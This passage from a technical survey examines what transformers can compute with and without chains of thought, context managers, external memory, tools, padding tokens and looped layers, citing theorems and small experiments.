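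Attention makes the first two operations harder than they sound, because it computes averages and not sums. If the moves add up to *h*, the model gets *h*/*i* at token *i* but *h*/*j* at token *j*, so the same cell has different numbers at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with layer normalization, a standard step that shifts a vector's entries so that their average is 0 and then scales the vector to a fixed length. They apply it to the vector

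$$\left(\frac{h}{i},\ \frac{1}{i},\ -\frac{h}{i},\ -\frac{1}{i}\right)$$

Scaling removes the common factor 1/*i*, so the result depends only on *h*. If two tokens belong to the same cell, their vectors are identical and get the highest possible attention score. A small extra term breaks ties in favor of the most recent match.

### What the simulation assumes

The transformer in this proof differs from deployed models in three ways. Its attention is "saturated", meaning each head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Its masking is strict, so a position can attend only to earlier positions and not to itself. It also uses "projected pre-norm", which can apply a matrix to the vector before normalizing it and so normalize only some of the entries, whereas many models normalize the whole vector before each part of a layer. The number of bits used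 for each number can also grow with the length of the text, in proportion to log(*n* + *t*(*n*)). The upper bounds hold with or without the special attention, masking and normalization.

Later work removes some of these assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also carry out any computation if their chains may be arbitrarily long. But *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reports that the number of tokens in that construction grows exponentially with the number of machine steps.

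Brösamle and Eckstein keep the number of tokens proportional to the number of steps, with softmax attention and coarse rounding, but their model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest computation it must handle. Each doubling of that length therefore adds a fixed number of layers. The model needs the extra layers partly for a binary search that finds the most recent visit to a cell. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for up to about 10³⁸ tokens, while the same kind of rounding can break the older constructions on short texts even with 32 bits. Whether the model has to grow is an open question.

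### Circuits, arithmetic and tables

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. The vector that marks a token's position also contains the next gate's type and identifies its two inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, and the feed-forward part computes the gate's output. Since any gate can use the output of the one before it, the circuit can be up to *T* gates deep, although the transformer has a fixed number of layers.

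This construction needs only a constant number of bits per number, and its vectors grow in length like log *n*. It omits layer normalization for simplicity, but Li and colleagues explain how to add it. The circuit is built into the position vectors, so each input length can have its own unrelated circuit. With polynomially many steps, the class of solvable problems is therefore P/poly, which is larger than P.

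In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied chains in ordinary mathematical notation, which look much more like the reasoning models write in practice than a gate-by-gate trace would. In one task, the model evaluates an arithmetic expression by doing one operation per line and copying the rest. In the other, it solves a system of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. Both tasks use arithmetic modulo a fixed prime, so that every number is a single token. Five layers with five attention heads each are enough for expressions of any length, and four layers are enough for the equations. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a model of fixed depth and polynomial width can't do either task without a chain.

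These chains are long because the model writes the expression out again after each operation. An expression with 100 operators takes about 10,000 tokens, even without brackets.

Feng and colleagues extend the result to dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller problems. One example is finding the edit distance between two words, which is the lowest total penalty for the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Each table entry gives the distance between a beginning of one word and a beginning of the other, and depends on at most three earlier entries. For two words of 20 letters, the table has 21 × 21 = 441 entries, counting empty beginnings. A transformer of constant size can write out the table entry by entry and then give the answer. In this proof, however, the model feeds numbers directly back into its input, rounded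 to the nearest allowed value, instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary.

Feng and colleagues also trained small models on four tasks. Models trained on worked examples to write out their steps needed only three layers to reach nearly perfect accuracy on all four. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. So training can produce weights that work, at least when the training examples include the steps.

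### The five-object problem with a written trace

The row ABCDE and its four swaps make a very short chain:

| Swap | Row written |
|---|---|
| Places 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| Places 3 and 5 | CBEDA |
| Places 2 and 4 | CDEBA |
| Places 1 and 4 | BDECA |

This chain has four tokens if the vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 possible rows, and 20 if the model writes each row letter by letter. Li and colleagues used five digits and two brackets for each arrangement, so the chain for 100 shuffles has 700 tokens. If the question is only about object A, the model can write just A's place after each swap (3, 5, 5, 5). The chain's length is proportional to the number of swaps in every case.

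The model needs very little storage here, because each row depends only on the previous row and the next swap. In the edit-distance table, the model has to look back a whole row of entries, and a Turing machine may return to a cell it last changed a million steps earlier. The chain provides storage in all three cases, whether or not the problem requires it.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, models without a chain mostly scored about 20% on this problem, no better than guessing one of five digits. Models with a chain learned it even with few layers. The worked steps may have helped by giving these models more information during training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without using them as input. With few layers, these models did much worse than those with a chain, which suggests that a chain helps because the model can use earlier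 steps as input.

He and colleagues varied the length of the chain in small transformers trained on a version of the task with 60 possible arrangements and up to 128 shuffles. Only the models that wrote one intermediate result per shuffle solved the task. In theory, a token could cover several shuffles, since a single pass can combine a few of them. This would shorten the chain by a constant factor, but its length would still grow in proportion to the number of shuffles.

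### How short a chain can be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for four problems without relying on any conjecture. The results apply to transformers with unique hard attention and fixed numbers of layers and heads, but vectors of any length.

| Problem | Minimum length, up to a constant factor | A chain that works |
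|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of 1s among *N* bits odd? | *N* | The parity so far, after each bit |
| Multiplication of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N*, for the middle digit alone | *N* log *N* tokens for the whole product, with the Fourier transform |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | The smaller half of the numbers, in order |
| Reachability in a graph with *E* one-way links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | A search outward from the start |

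The usual school method of multiplying two *N*-digit numbers takes about *N*² steps, so chains that follow it are much longer than necessary. For 1,000-digit numbers, *N*² is a million and *N* log₂ *N* is about 10,000.

The proof for parity sets some of the input bits and leaves the others open. Each head reads a single position, so the set bits can be chosen to make the heads read them instead of most of the open ones. Each activation then depends on only a few open bits, and their number does not grow with *N*. Setting those few bits determines the first token of the chain, setting a few more determines the second, and so on. If the chain is much shorter than *N*, this determines the answer while most of the bits are still open. But flipping any open bit changes the parity, so such a chain can't always be right.

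The same argument doesn't apply to every problem that depends on the whole input. For example, one attention head can decide whether all bits are 1 by checking for a 0, without a chain of thought.

Amiri and colleagues show that if a finite automaton can solve a problem, transformers with unique hard attention need no chain for it when it is in AC0, and a chain of at least linear length otherwise. The five-object problem is outside AC0, so these transformers provably need a linear chain for it.

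These bounds don't carry over directly to softmax attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, and theorists have found weights with which a transformer computes parity in a single pass. Amiri and colleagues still consider their bounds relevant, because trained transformers have great difficulty with functions whose value changes when almost any single input bit is flipped. They leave open whether another type of attention allows chains of less than linear length that models can learn in practice. The bounds are also for the worst case, so shorter chains might be enough for most inputs.

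*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) models attention with a different limitation. It cuts the text in two at an arbitrary point and assumes that, for each new token, only a fixed amount of information can cross the cut. That information is a few bits that summarize the first part and a few tokens that the second part selects from it. Parity is easy in this model, since one bit summarizes the first part. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s requires a chain of linear length, because the summary would have to include a count, which doesn't fit in a fixed number of bits. Reachability requires a chain proportional to the number of links. The two models of attention disagree about parity, but both give a linear bound for reachability, which makes that bound more convincing.

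Some problems that need a chain of thought need only a short one. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, following a trail of references through a list takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the trail, even if the list is far longer.

They also tested the language model GPT-5.2 on the three problems for which they had proved linear bounds. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input, and accuracy fell substantially when they set the token budget too low. The growth alone is weak evidence that the tokens are necessary, because models often write far more than the bounds require. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, although a model might also do badly on a small budget because it never learned to write concisely.

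A general argument shows that transformers using softmax attention with logarithmic precision need long chains for some problems. Running a transformer with a chain of *t* tokens takes about (*n* + *t*)² operations. If every algorithm for a problem needs $n^{10}$ steps, the chain must have about $n^5$ tokens, or the transformer would be a faster algorithm. By a classical theorem, such problems exist for every exponent. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the argument reveals little about familiar problems, because hardly anyone has proved that a specific one takes so long. The argument does show that chains of polynomial length cannot solve NP-hard problems unless P = NP.

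### One long chain or many short ones

Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a vote among many short attempts can't always replace one long chain, though a developer might prefer the vote because long chains are slow to write and short attempts can run in parallel. Their example is the problem of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a third point, *s*. If TC0 does not contain L, a vote among polynomially many attempts of constant length fails on this problem, but one chain of polynomial length can solve it by searching the graph from *s*.

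This leaves out chains of moderate length. To study them, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simpler model in which each step reveals the neighbors of one point, and the search can only continue from points it has already seen. Their graph has *d* junctions in a row, with two paths from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. Nothing at the junction shows which path is shorter. A disconnected copy of this network contains the wrong destination.

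Suppose there are 120 junctions and each attempt can take only as many steps as the shortest route. To succeed, an attempt would have to guess right at almost every junction. By the paper's formula, an attempt then gives the right answer at most 50.005% of the time, and a vote would need more than 20 million attempts to be right two times out of three. With 240 junctions, it would need about 10¹⁶ attempts. But with 120 junctions, a single attempt that can take 2⅔ times as many steps as the shortest route is right more than 99.8% of the time.

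Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to think a transformer's chain is subject to similar restrictions, but they don't prove it. For example, a transformer might look several points ahead in one pass. Their experiments do show the same pattern. When they shortened the chains of a small model trained on the task, or of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the models needed many more attempts to make up for a small cut in length.

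Each token a standard transformer writes adds storage as well as a serial step, so long computations take a lot of storage and compute even when the task needs almost no memory. To track five objects through a million swaps, a model only has to store which of 120 possible orders they are in. But if it writes out the order after every swap, the text grows to at least a million tokens, and the model attends to all of it unless something removes the old entries.

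## When does an agent need memory beyond its context window?

Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, and seven bits are enough to store which order they are in, because seven bits can take 2⁷ = 128 values. In general, a system with *B* bits of writable state has at most $2^B$ configurations. If the system is deterministic, its future behavior depends only on its current configuration and future input.

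For a language model without files or other stores, the writable state is the text in its context window. Suppose the window holds 256,000 tokens and the vocabulary has 130,000 entries. Each token carries at most log₂ 130,000 ≈ 17 bits, so a full window carries at most about 4.35 million bits, or roughly half a megabyte. The KV cache for such a window can take up gigabytes, but it adds no possible states, because the tokens determine its content as long as the software discards entries that depend on deleted text. Ordinary prose is also much more predictable than random tokens, so in practice a full window carries far less information.

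The number $2^{4{,}350{,}000}$ has about 1.3 million digits, so the model could run for longer than the age of the universe without repeating a configuration. But it can't keep more than half a megabyte of information about what it has read.

In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a system needs at least *n* bits of state to read two *n*-bit strings, one after the other, and decide whether they are identical. If the system has fewer than $2^n$ configurations, two different first strings *u* and *u′* leave it in the same one. When *u* then arrives as the second string, the system gives the same answer in both cases, and one of the answers is wrong. The model above therefore can't reliably compare two one-megabyte files that it reads once, one after the other.

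The proof assumes a deterministic system. If rare errors are acceptable, a system can compare short random fingerprints of the two files instead. But if the system must report one bit of a file and learns which bit only after reading the file, it must have kept a large part of the file, even if rare errors are acceptable. The proof also assumes that the system can't reread the first file, which retrieval would allow.

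### What happens to text that no longer fits

An agent that works for days produces more text than its context window can hold, so the software around the model has to choose which tokens to give the model next. Cui, Wei and He (2026) call this software a context manager in *Position*. They keep the model's weights, precision and window length fixed and compare what the whole system can compute with different context managers.

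| Context manager | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | At most what a finite automaton can |
| Keeps all text in a queue, where the model reads at the front and adds one token at the back | Exactly what a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input |
| Lets the model read and write an unbounded memory | Everything that any computer can |

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that summarizes earlier text. After a summary, everything the system retains about the past has to fit in the window, so the counting argument applies. Such a system can't check the addition of arbitrarily long binary numbers, for example. (Coding agents can usually write files too, which the first row leaves out.)

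In the second row, text outside the window waits in a queue, and a window of two tokens is enough. The queue never grows, because each step removes one token and adds one. If the model can add two tokens for each one removed, the queue can grow and the system becomes universal, meaning it can carry out any computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) uses such a queue to show that an "unaided" language model can simulate a universal Turing machine. Even without a separate database, something outside the network has to store the part of the queue that the window doesn't cover.

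### How long the window has to be

When a model keeps its whole chain of thought, the window has to be as long as the computation. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that it only has to be as long as the computation's workspace:

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)] \quad \text{for } s(n) \ge n$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a transformer can solve with a window proportional to *s*(*n*), if its parameters take up a fixed number of bits and it can write for as long as it needs. The right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve with a tape proportional to *s*(*n*).

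In one direction the proof is simple, since a Turing machine can keep the last *s*(*n*) tokens on its tape and work out the next one. In the other direction, the transformer uses its window as a queue that holds the machine's tape. One layer with one attention head is enough:

1. The head reads the oldest token in the window, which contains the next tape symbol. The newest token contains the machine's current state.
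2. The feed-forward part looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol.
3. The model writes the new state and symbol as its next token, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

The tape therefore passes through the window repeatedly. One step of the machine can take a full pass over the tape, so simulating *t* steps on *s* cells may require about *t* × *s* tokens. For a million steps on a thousand cells, the model may write a billion tokens, although the window holds only about a thousand at a time.

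The saving in memory is greatest for problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the puzzle, but probably not in polynomial time.

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra factor of *s* by erasing finished work. The model writes one marker when it starts a subproblem, another before the subproblem's answer and a third after it. When the third appears, the software deletes the intermediate steps and all three markers, and keeps the answer. Subproblems can be nested, like function calls in a program.

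With this method, a transformer can simulate *T* steps of a Turing machine that uses *S* cells by writing a number of tokens proportional to *T*, while the text never gets longer than a constant times *S*. The model condenses its text only when the text is more than twice as long as the state it needs to keep, so copying the state takes about as many tokens as the steps since the last deletion. If it condensed after every step, it would have to copy the whole state each time, which could take up to *S* tokens per step. Li and Wang point out that the transformer in this construction needs more bits as inputs get longer, while theirs does not.

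Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers to work this way. One task was evaluating logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists". For formulas with ten variables, erasing reduced the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. Another task was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses determine who owns the fish. A model with 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token window solved 97% of these puzzles with erasing and 25% without.

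Without erasure, the working for the puzzle ran to as many as 151,192 tokens, and the software cut it off at the end of the context window. The comparison therefore measures the effect of running out of context. An algorithm had also marked up the examples from which the models learned when to erase, so the experiment does not show whether a general-purpose model would learn this from ordinary training.

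Yang and colleagues also argue that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, an ordinary chain of thought for SAT must be exponentially long. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so this argument no longer shows that SAT needs such long chains. Polynomial-length chains still can't solve SAT unless P = NP, and they can't evaluate formulas with "for all" and "there exists" unless P = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

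### A fixed model with a read-write store

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an existing language model becomes universal when it can use an unbounded memory. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Schuurmans left its weights unchanged and connected it to a dictionary that stores pieces of text under names. A short program repeats four steps:

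1. Fetch the prompt stored under the name "op".
2. Insert any stored values that the prompt refers to.
3. Run the model on the prompt.
4. Carry out the assignments in the model's output, such as storing a 0 under "42" and a new prompt under "op".

Each prompt describes one state of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. If the machine is in state A and its current cell contains 0, for example, the model has to output assignments that write a 0, move one cell to the right and switch to state B. One of the states ignores the symbol, so only 29 cases can occur. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 with randomness switched off, and it gave the right output every time. Longer computations only repeat these cases, so this test completes the proof.

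A table with 29 rows could replace the model here, so the universality comes almost entirely from the memory. The system was still hard to build in 2023. Some other language models failed, and Schuurmans could not get Flan-U-PaLM to reliably handle instructions with an "else".

### One transformer compared with an agent

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that, without external memory, a single fixed transformer with finite precision fails on some problems, even if its context window has no limit and it can write a chain of thought.

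One such problem is adding up 1 + 1 + … + 1. Two effects of rounding cause the failure. First, the numbers that encode the distance between two tokens start to repeat after some fixed distance. Second, softmax divides by a sum over all tokens. With enough identical tokens, this sum exceeds the largest number the format can represent, and all the attention weights become zero. Past a certain length, the model therefore gives the same output for *k* ones as for *k* − *C* ones, where *C* is a constant, although the correct answers differ. The same happens with any problem whose answer keeps changing as a pattern in the input repeats.

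For a model with 32 layers that keeps three decimal places, the formulas in the proof may not guarantee a failure until about 200 billion repetitions.

Infinite precision would prevent these rounding effects, but Qiao and colleagues prove a different limit for that case. Suppose someone changes a single token in an input of *n* tokens, other than the last one. In a transformer with *L* layers, the final output vector then changes by at most

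$$C\,\frac{\ln^{L-1}(n)}{n}$$

where *C* depends on the model but not on the input. The reason is that attention spreads out. The scores in a fixed model stay within fixed bounds, so at position *j* no single token gets more than a constant times 1/*j* of the attention. After the first layer, the change at position *j* is therefore at most about 1/*j*. The second layer averages these changes over all earlier positions, which gives

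$$\frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\frac{1}{i} \approx \frac{\ln j}{j}$$

and each further layer adds another factor of ln *j*.

Changing one digit in an arithmetic expression changes the answer, however long the expression is. On long inputs, the model must therefore choose different tokens based on almost identical vectors. Qiao and colleagues conclude that it can't score the right token above the others by any fixed margin at all lengths. A model that always picks the top-scoring token doesn't need a fixed margin. For this case, they prove that training has zero probability of finding weights that work at every length if the model can choose among only a limited number of different chains. Whether an infinite-precision transformer can succeed without such conditions is an open question.

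The bound is of little use for deployed models. With 32 layers, ln³¹(*n*) is larger than *n* for every realistic input, up to about 10⁶⁸ tokens. Qiao and colleagues also state that the bound doesn't hold for finite precision, which all real models have.

Their agent consists of two finite-precision transformers, a memory and a few simple tools. To simulate a Turing machine, it repeats this cycle:

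1. The decision module checks whether the memory contains a sign that the machine has halted.
2. If not, a search tool copies the few symbols around the machine's current cell.
3. The execution module works out what these symbols should be after one step of the machine.
4. A replacement tool writes them back to memory.

For a computation of *t* steps, the decision module runs at most *t* + 1 times. The execution module only has to process a short piece of text, so its limited precision is enough. One transformer can serve as both modules if a special token marks which one is required. For every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that produces the same outputs, so agents are Turing complete.

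Qiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, using three models. In one version, the model had to solve the whole expression in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the agent version, one model call chose the next operation, another computed it, and a program stored the result. At 30 operators, the agent version was more accurate by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. Across all lengths, it raised GLM4.5-air's accuracy from 72.9% to 83.4%. That model's mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but its cut-off or badly formatted responses rose from 11 to 90.

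On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single response, and sometimes did worse. It makes two calls per operation, and an error in any call can make the final answer wrong. If each call were independently right 99% of the time, the agent would correctly evaluate only 55% of expressions with 30 operators, which take 60 calls.

The experiment is evidence that dividing work into small steps helps, but it doesn't test the theorem, because every expression fit easily into the models' windows. The agent could also use more tokens, with 512 per call, or about 30,000 over 60 calls, compared with 1,024 for a single response. Rewriting a 30-operator expression after each operation takes 900 numbers and operators in total, and most likely more tokens, so a single response had barely enough room to show every step. Still, GLM4.5-air's single responses rarely failed because they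 were cut off, so the limit didn't directly cause most of its errors.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

Li and Wang's transformer, with finite precision and a fixed number of parameters, can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. They make different assumptions from Qiao and colleagues, who proved what sounds like the opposite.

| | Li and Wang | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
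| Position encoding | Changes with the length of the window | The same at every length |
| Attention | Only the highest-scoring positions count | Softmax, with rounding |
| Window | As long as the workspace requires | Covers the whole text |
| What must stay fixed | Everything except the window and the position encoding | The entire model |

The difference in position encoding is the most important. Li and Wang's attention head has to find the token exactly *s*(*n*) − 1 places back, and the position encoding contains this distance, so lengthening the window requires changing the encoding but no other part of the model. Qiao and colleagues don't allow even the encoding to change. The type of attention also matters, because a head that attends only to the top-scoring token doesn't spread its attention over a long text and has no large sum that could overflow.

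Cui and colleagues call this the difference between a fixed system and a "scaling family", in which longer inputs get a different model. They count Li and Wang's result, and most earlier proofs that transformers are Turing complete, as scaling families. A construction with fixed parameters can still be a scaling family if its context window has to grow. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) describes a single transformer that can run any program given in its prompt, but lists its unbounded context window as a limitation.

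Li and Wang's theorem is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much context a task requires, because it relates the size of the window to the size of the workspace. But a deployed model with a window of 256,000 tokens, fixed weights and no external memory is still a finite automaton under either set of assumptions, so it isn't universal.

### Which tools add power

Zubić and colleagues worked out when a tool lets a model compute something it otherwise couldn't. They consider recurrent models, which read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size state. With finite precision and *B* bits of state, such a model has at most $2^B$ configurations. The model can send a tool commands from one finite list and receive answers from another.

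If the tool's memory has a finite number *M* of possible contents, a somewhat larger model can do the same job without the tool by keeping track of both the original model's state and the tool's. This takes log₂ *M* extra bits plus a small constant. For example, a tool with one megabyte of memory adds about eight million bits. The combined system is still a finite automaton.

This result requires the tool to process its input in a finite-state way as well. Otherwise, a tool with one bit of memory could solve an arbitrarily hard problem while loading the input and then return the answer as that bit.

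An unbounded tape is enough to make the system universal. The tool only has to read the current cell, write a symbol to it, and move one cell left or right. To simulate a Turing machine with *Q* states and *G* symbols, the model itself needs a number of bits proportional to log *Q* + log *G*, however long the input. The tape also lets a single small model compare strings of any length, whereas comparing strings of length *n* without it takes $2^n$ configurations. Zubić and colleagues stress that the tape moves memory outside the model without reducing the total. They leave open how much the model would gain from weaker tools, such as counters, stacks and write-only stores.

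These theorems are about recurrent models, but the argument about finite tools also applies to a transformer with a fixed window and precision. As Schuurmans notes, a deterministic language model with a limited input length is also a finite automaton.

A tool can also do the computing itself. Cui and colleagues point out that any system that can run Python programs with unlimited memory is Turing complete, whatever the language model contributes. So theorists who want to learn what memory adds to a model have to restrict the tools to simple operations.

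### What a lookup can and cannot supply

Many systems can search a fixed collection of documents but can't write to it, so retrieval adds no writable state. For any given collection, a system with *B* bits still has at most $2^B$ configurations. Retrieval does free up space, because the system doesn't have to remember what it can look up again. To compare two one-megabyte files, the system can fetch one byte from each, check that they match and go on to the next pair. Storing its position in the files takes about 20 bits. A treasure hunt in which each clue names the next location works the same way.

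A system needs writable memory, not just read-only access, when a task produces many intermediate results that it will need later. Suppose a spreadsheet has 100 million cells that each hold yes or no, and each formula depends on earlier cells. A window with 4.35 million bits can't hold all the results. The system could recompute a result whenever it needs one, but that may require recomputing earlier results too, and the work can grow exponentially. No one knows a method that works for every spreadsheet with only logarithmic memory, and if L ≠ P, no such method exists. With a writable store, the system can compute each cell once and save the result.

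Recurrent models save memory because their state doesn't grow with the text, but for the same reason they can't look back at an earlier passage. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that if the state grows more slowly than the input, a recurrent model can't reliably recall the value that belongs to a given key. It also can't determine whether a graph is a tree (connected, with no loops). A chain of thought doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the model writes has to pass through the same small state when the model reads it.

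Wen and colleagues then let the model search its context for text that matches a pattern. With repeated searches and a chain of thought, recurrent models can solve every problem in P. Adding a single transformer layer at the end of the network has the same effect. Searching the context goes well beyond read-only retrieval because the context includes the model's own output. The model can write a token and find it later, which in effect gives it a read-write memory.

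They also trained small models, with 0.5 to 2 million parameters, to recognize trees among graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. Without a chain of thought, both the transformers and the Mamba-type recurrent models failed. With a chain of thought but no search, the recurrent models got worse quickly as the graphs grew. With search, all the models were almost perfect.

The number of searches matters as well as their content. If a model looks something up once and then answers, it writes a short query, the tool compares the query with all entries, which it can do in parallel, and the model reads the result. This takes a fixed number of shallow stages, so it stays within TC0, like a single forward pass. The lookup may give the model a fact it didn't have, but it adds hardly any serial steps.

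One lookup helps with the five-object problem only if the collection already contains the answer. Ten swaps are possible with five places, so a table covering every list of 100 swaps would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Lookups add serial steps when each one depends on the result of the last. In a treasure hunt with 50 clues, the agent needs 50 searches if each search returns one clue, but fewer if the tool follows the trail itself.

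### Does any of this matter for finite tasks?

Turing completeness is about inputs of unlimited length, which no agent will receive. Real disks are finite, so an agent with a one-terabyte disk is still a finite automaton, just as a laptop is. Any task with finitely many possible inputs also has a finite table of answers that solves it. Turing completeness alone therefore can't show that an agent needs memory outside its context window for any particular job. It also implies little about skill, since a system with 29 simple rules and unlimited memory can be Turing complete.

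The counting argument is more useful here because it gives a number for every input length. For example, comparing two strings of *n* bits, each read once, takes *n* bits of state. In a practical task, an agent needs memory outside its context window if, at any point, the window can't hold all the information that the agent must keep and can neither look up again nor recompute in reasonable time.

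By this standard, many difficult tasks need no external memory. A long calculation may require only a few pages of current results, as long as something removes the old ones, and a window of 256,000 tokens has room for several hundred pages. Other tasks clearly do need external memory. An agent that keeps the accounts of ten million customers has to save their balances outside its window, even though each update is trivial. An agent writing a program much larger than half a megabyte, which is about what the window holds, also has to store finished parts elsewhere. A window ten times as long would hold about five megabytes, while a one-terabyte disk holds almost two million times as much as the original window.

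These statements all concern capacity, and the proofs of universality also assume that every step is correct. Real models make mistakes, and external memory preserves them. In Qiao and colleagues' agent, a wrong result went into memory and affected every later round. More memory lets an agent take on longer tasks, but it doesn't make each step more reliable.

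## Can the extra computation be kept inside the model?

Written steps give a transformer both serial depth and storage. A designer can also try to supply these inside the network, with blank tokens, more layers, a running state, or a path that returns vectors to the first layer. Some of these changes add no serial steps, and the others usually slow training.

### Blank tokens add parallel work

Padding tokens, also called pause tokens, are blanks that the software appends to the input. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes them as a chain of thought in which every token is the same blank symbol. Because the blanks never vary, the network can process them all in one forward pass.

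Padding tokens help a model check many possibilities at once. Suppose a prompt lists 100 numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to 1,000. With a million padding tokens, the network can use one for each choice of a first, second and third number. At each padding token, it retrieves the three numbers through attention and adds them. At the final token, it checks whether any sum equals 1,000. A list of 10,000 numbers would need a trillion padding tokens, but no more layers.

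The general proof uses logical formulas whose variables stand for positions in the input, with phrases such as "for every position" and "for most pairs of positions". If a formula has *k* variables, $n^k$ padding tokens are enough to have a separate token for each combination of positions. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. These formulas describe exactly the problems in TC0, so a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many padding tokens can solve every problem in TC0 and, by the earlier upper bound, no others.

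London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, get the same result by simulating a circuit directly. Each gate and each wire gets its own padding token, and two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. They also show that constant-precision transformers match AC0 with polynomially many padding tokens but fall short of it without them, at least if each input length can have its own model.

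Blanks can't replace layers, though. London and Kanade prove that, for every fixed depth, constant-precision transformers with padding can solve more problems at some greater fixed depth. In the five-object problem, a million extra positions would reach layer 2 at the same time as the original ones, so no position could start from another's finished result.

The experimental evidence on padding is mixed. London and Kanade's two-layer models learned parity with pause tokens and seemed unable to learn it without them. London and Kanade also cite two studies of padding. In one, training with up to 50 pause tokens raised scores on mathematics and common-sense questions. In the other, replacing a model's written reasoning with dots lowered its performance. The theory predicts this if the words carried intermediate results, although the model may also have done worse because it had never learned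 to use dots.

### Depth that grows with the input

A transformer can track five objects through a list of swaps if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A looped transformer gets these layers without extra parameters. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages, a block of eight layers runs ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times, followed by nine more layers. For 1,000 swaps, the block runs ten times, so the computation is 89 layers deep but uses 17 sets of weights. The same weights work for every length. An ordinary transformer needs only 45 layers for this list, because each layer can have its round number built in, while a looped block must compute it.

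Graph connectivity needs both depth and padding. The input has one token for each pair of points, and there is one padding token for each pair combined with a possible midpoint. Each round of the path-doubling method takes two layers:

1. The padding token for (*i*, *k*, *j*) checks whether the paths found so far lead from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*.
2. The token for (*i*, *j*) checks whether any midpoint *k* worked.

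The network has 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 are enough for about two billion. The number of padding tokens becomes impractical long before the number of layers does, because the construction uses *n*³ of them, which is 2.1 million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for two billion.

Merrill and Sabharwal also ran their width experiment with depth instead. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of shuffles. For a model of *d* layers, the longest list *n* that it could track fits

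$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

with *r*² = 0.93. By this formula, a 6-layer model can handle about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 310. Four times the depth therefore buys more than thirteen times the length, whereas eight times the width bought only about three times the length.

The theory predicts that ordinary transformers need 4 more layers each time the number of shuffles doubles, close to the measured 4.8. The trained models needed fewer layers in total than the theoretical construction. For 256 shuffles, the construction has 37 layers, while the formula for the trained models gives 23. The trained models had to be right only 95% of the time, and the construction was not designed to use as few layers as possible. The training data also made the task easier by including the correct arrangement after every shuffle, not just at the end. The experiment shows that training can find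 log-depth solutions under these conditions, but ordinary text rarely includes so many intermediate answers.

In their work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with about (log *n*)^*d* loops and polynomially many blanks solve exactly the problems in TC^*d*, the class for threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to (log *n*)^*d*. Even with *d* = 1, this includes every problem in NL, because a fixed number of layers can rewrite any NL problem as a question about connections in a graph, which the looped layers then answer.

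Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that a parallel computer can solve very quickly with polynomially many processors. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If they are right, a model can't solve a P-complete problem, such as the large spreadsheet of yes-or-no cells, by looping a number of times that is a fixed power of log *n*, however large the power, but it can solve one by writing out a chain of polynomial length.

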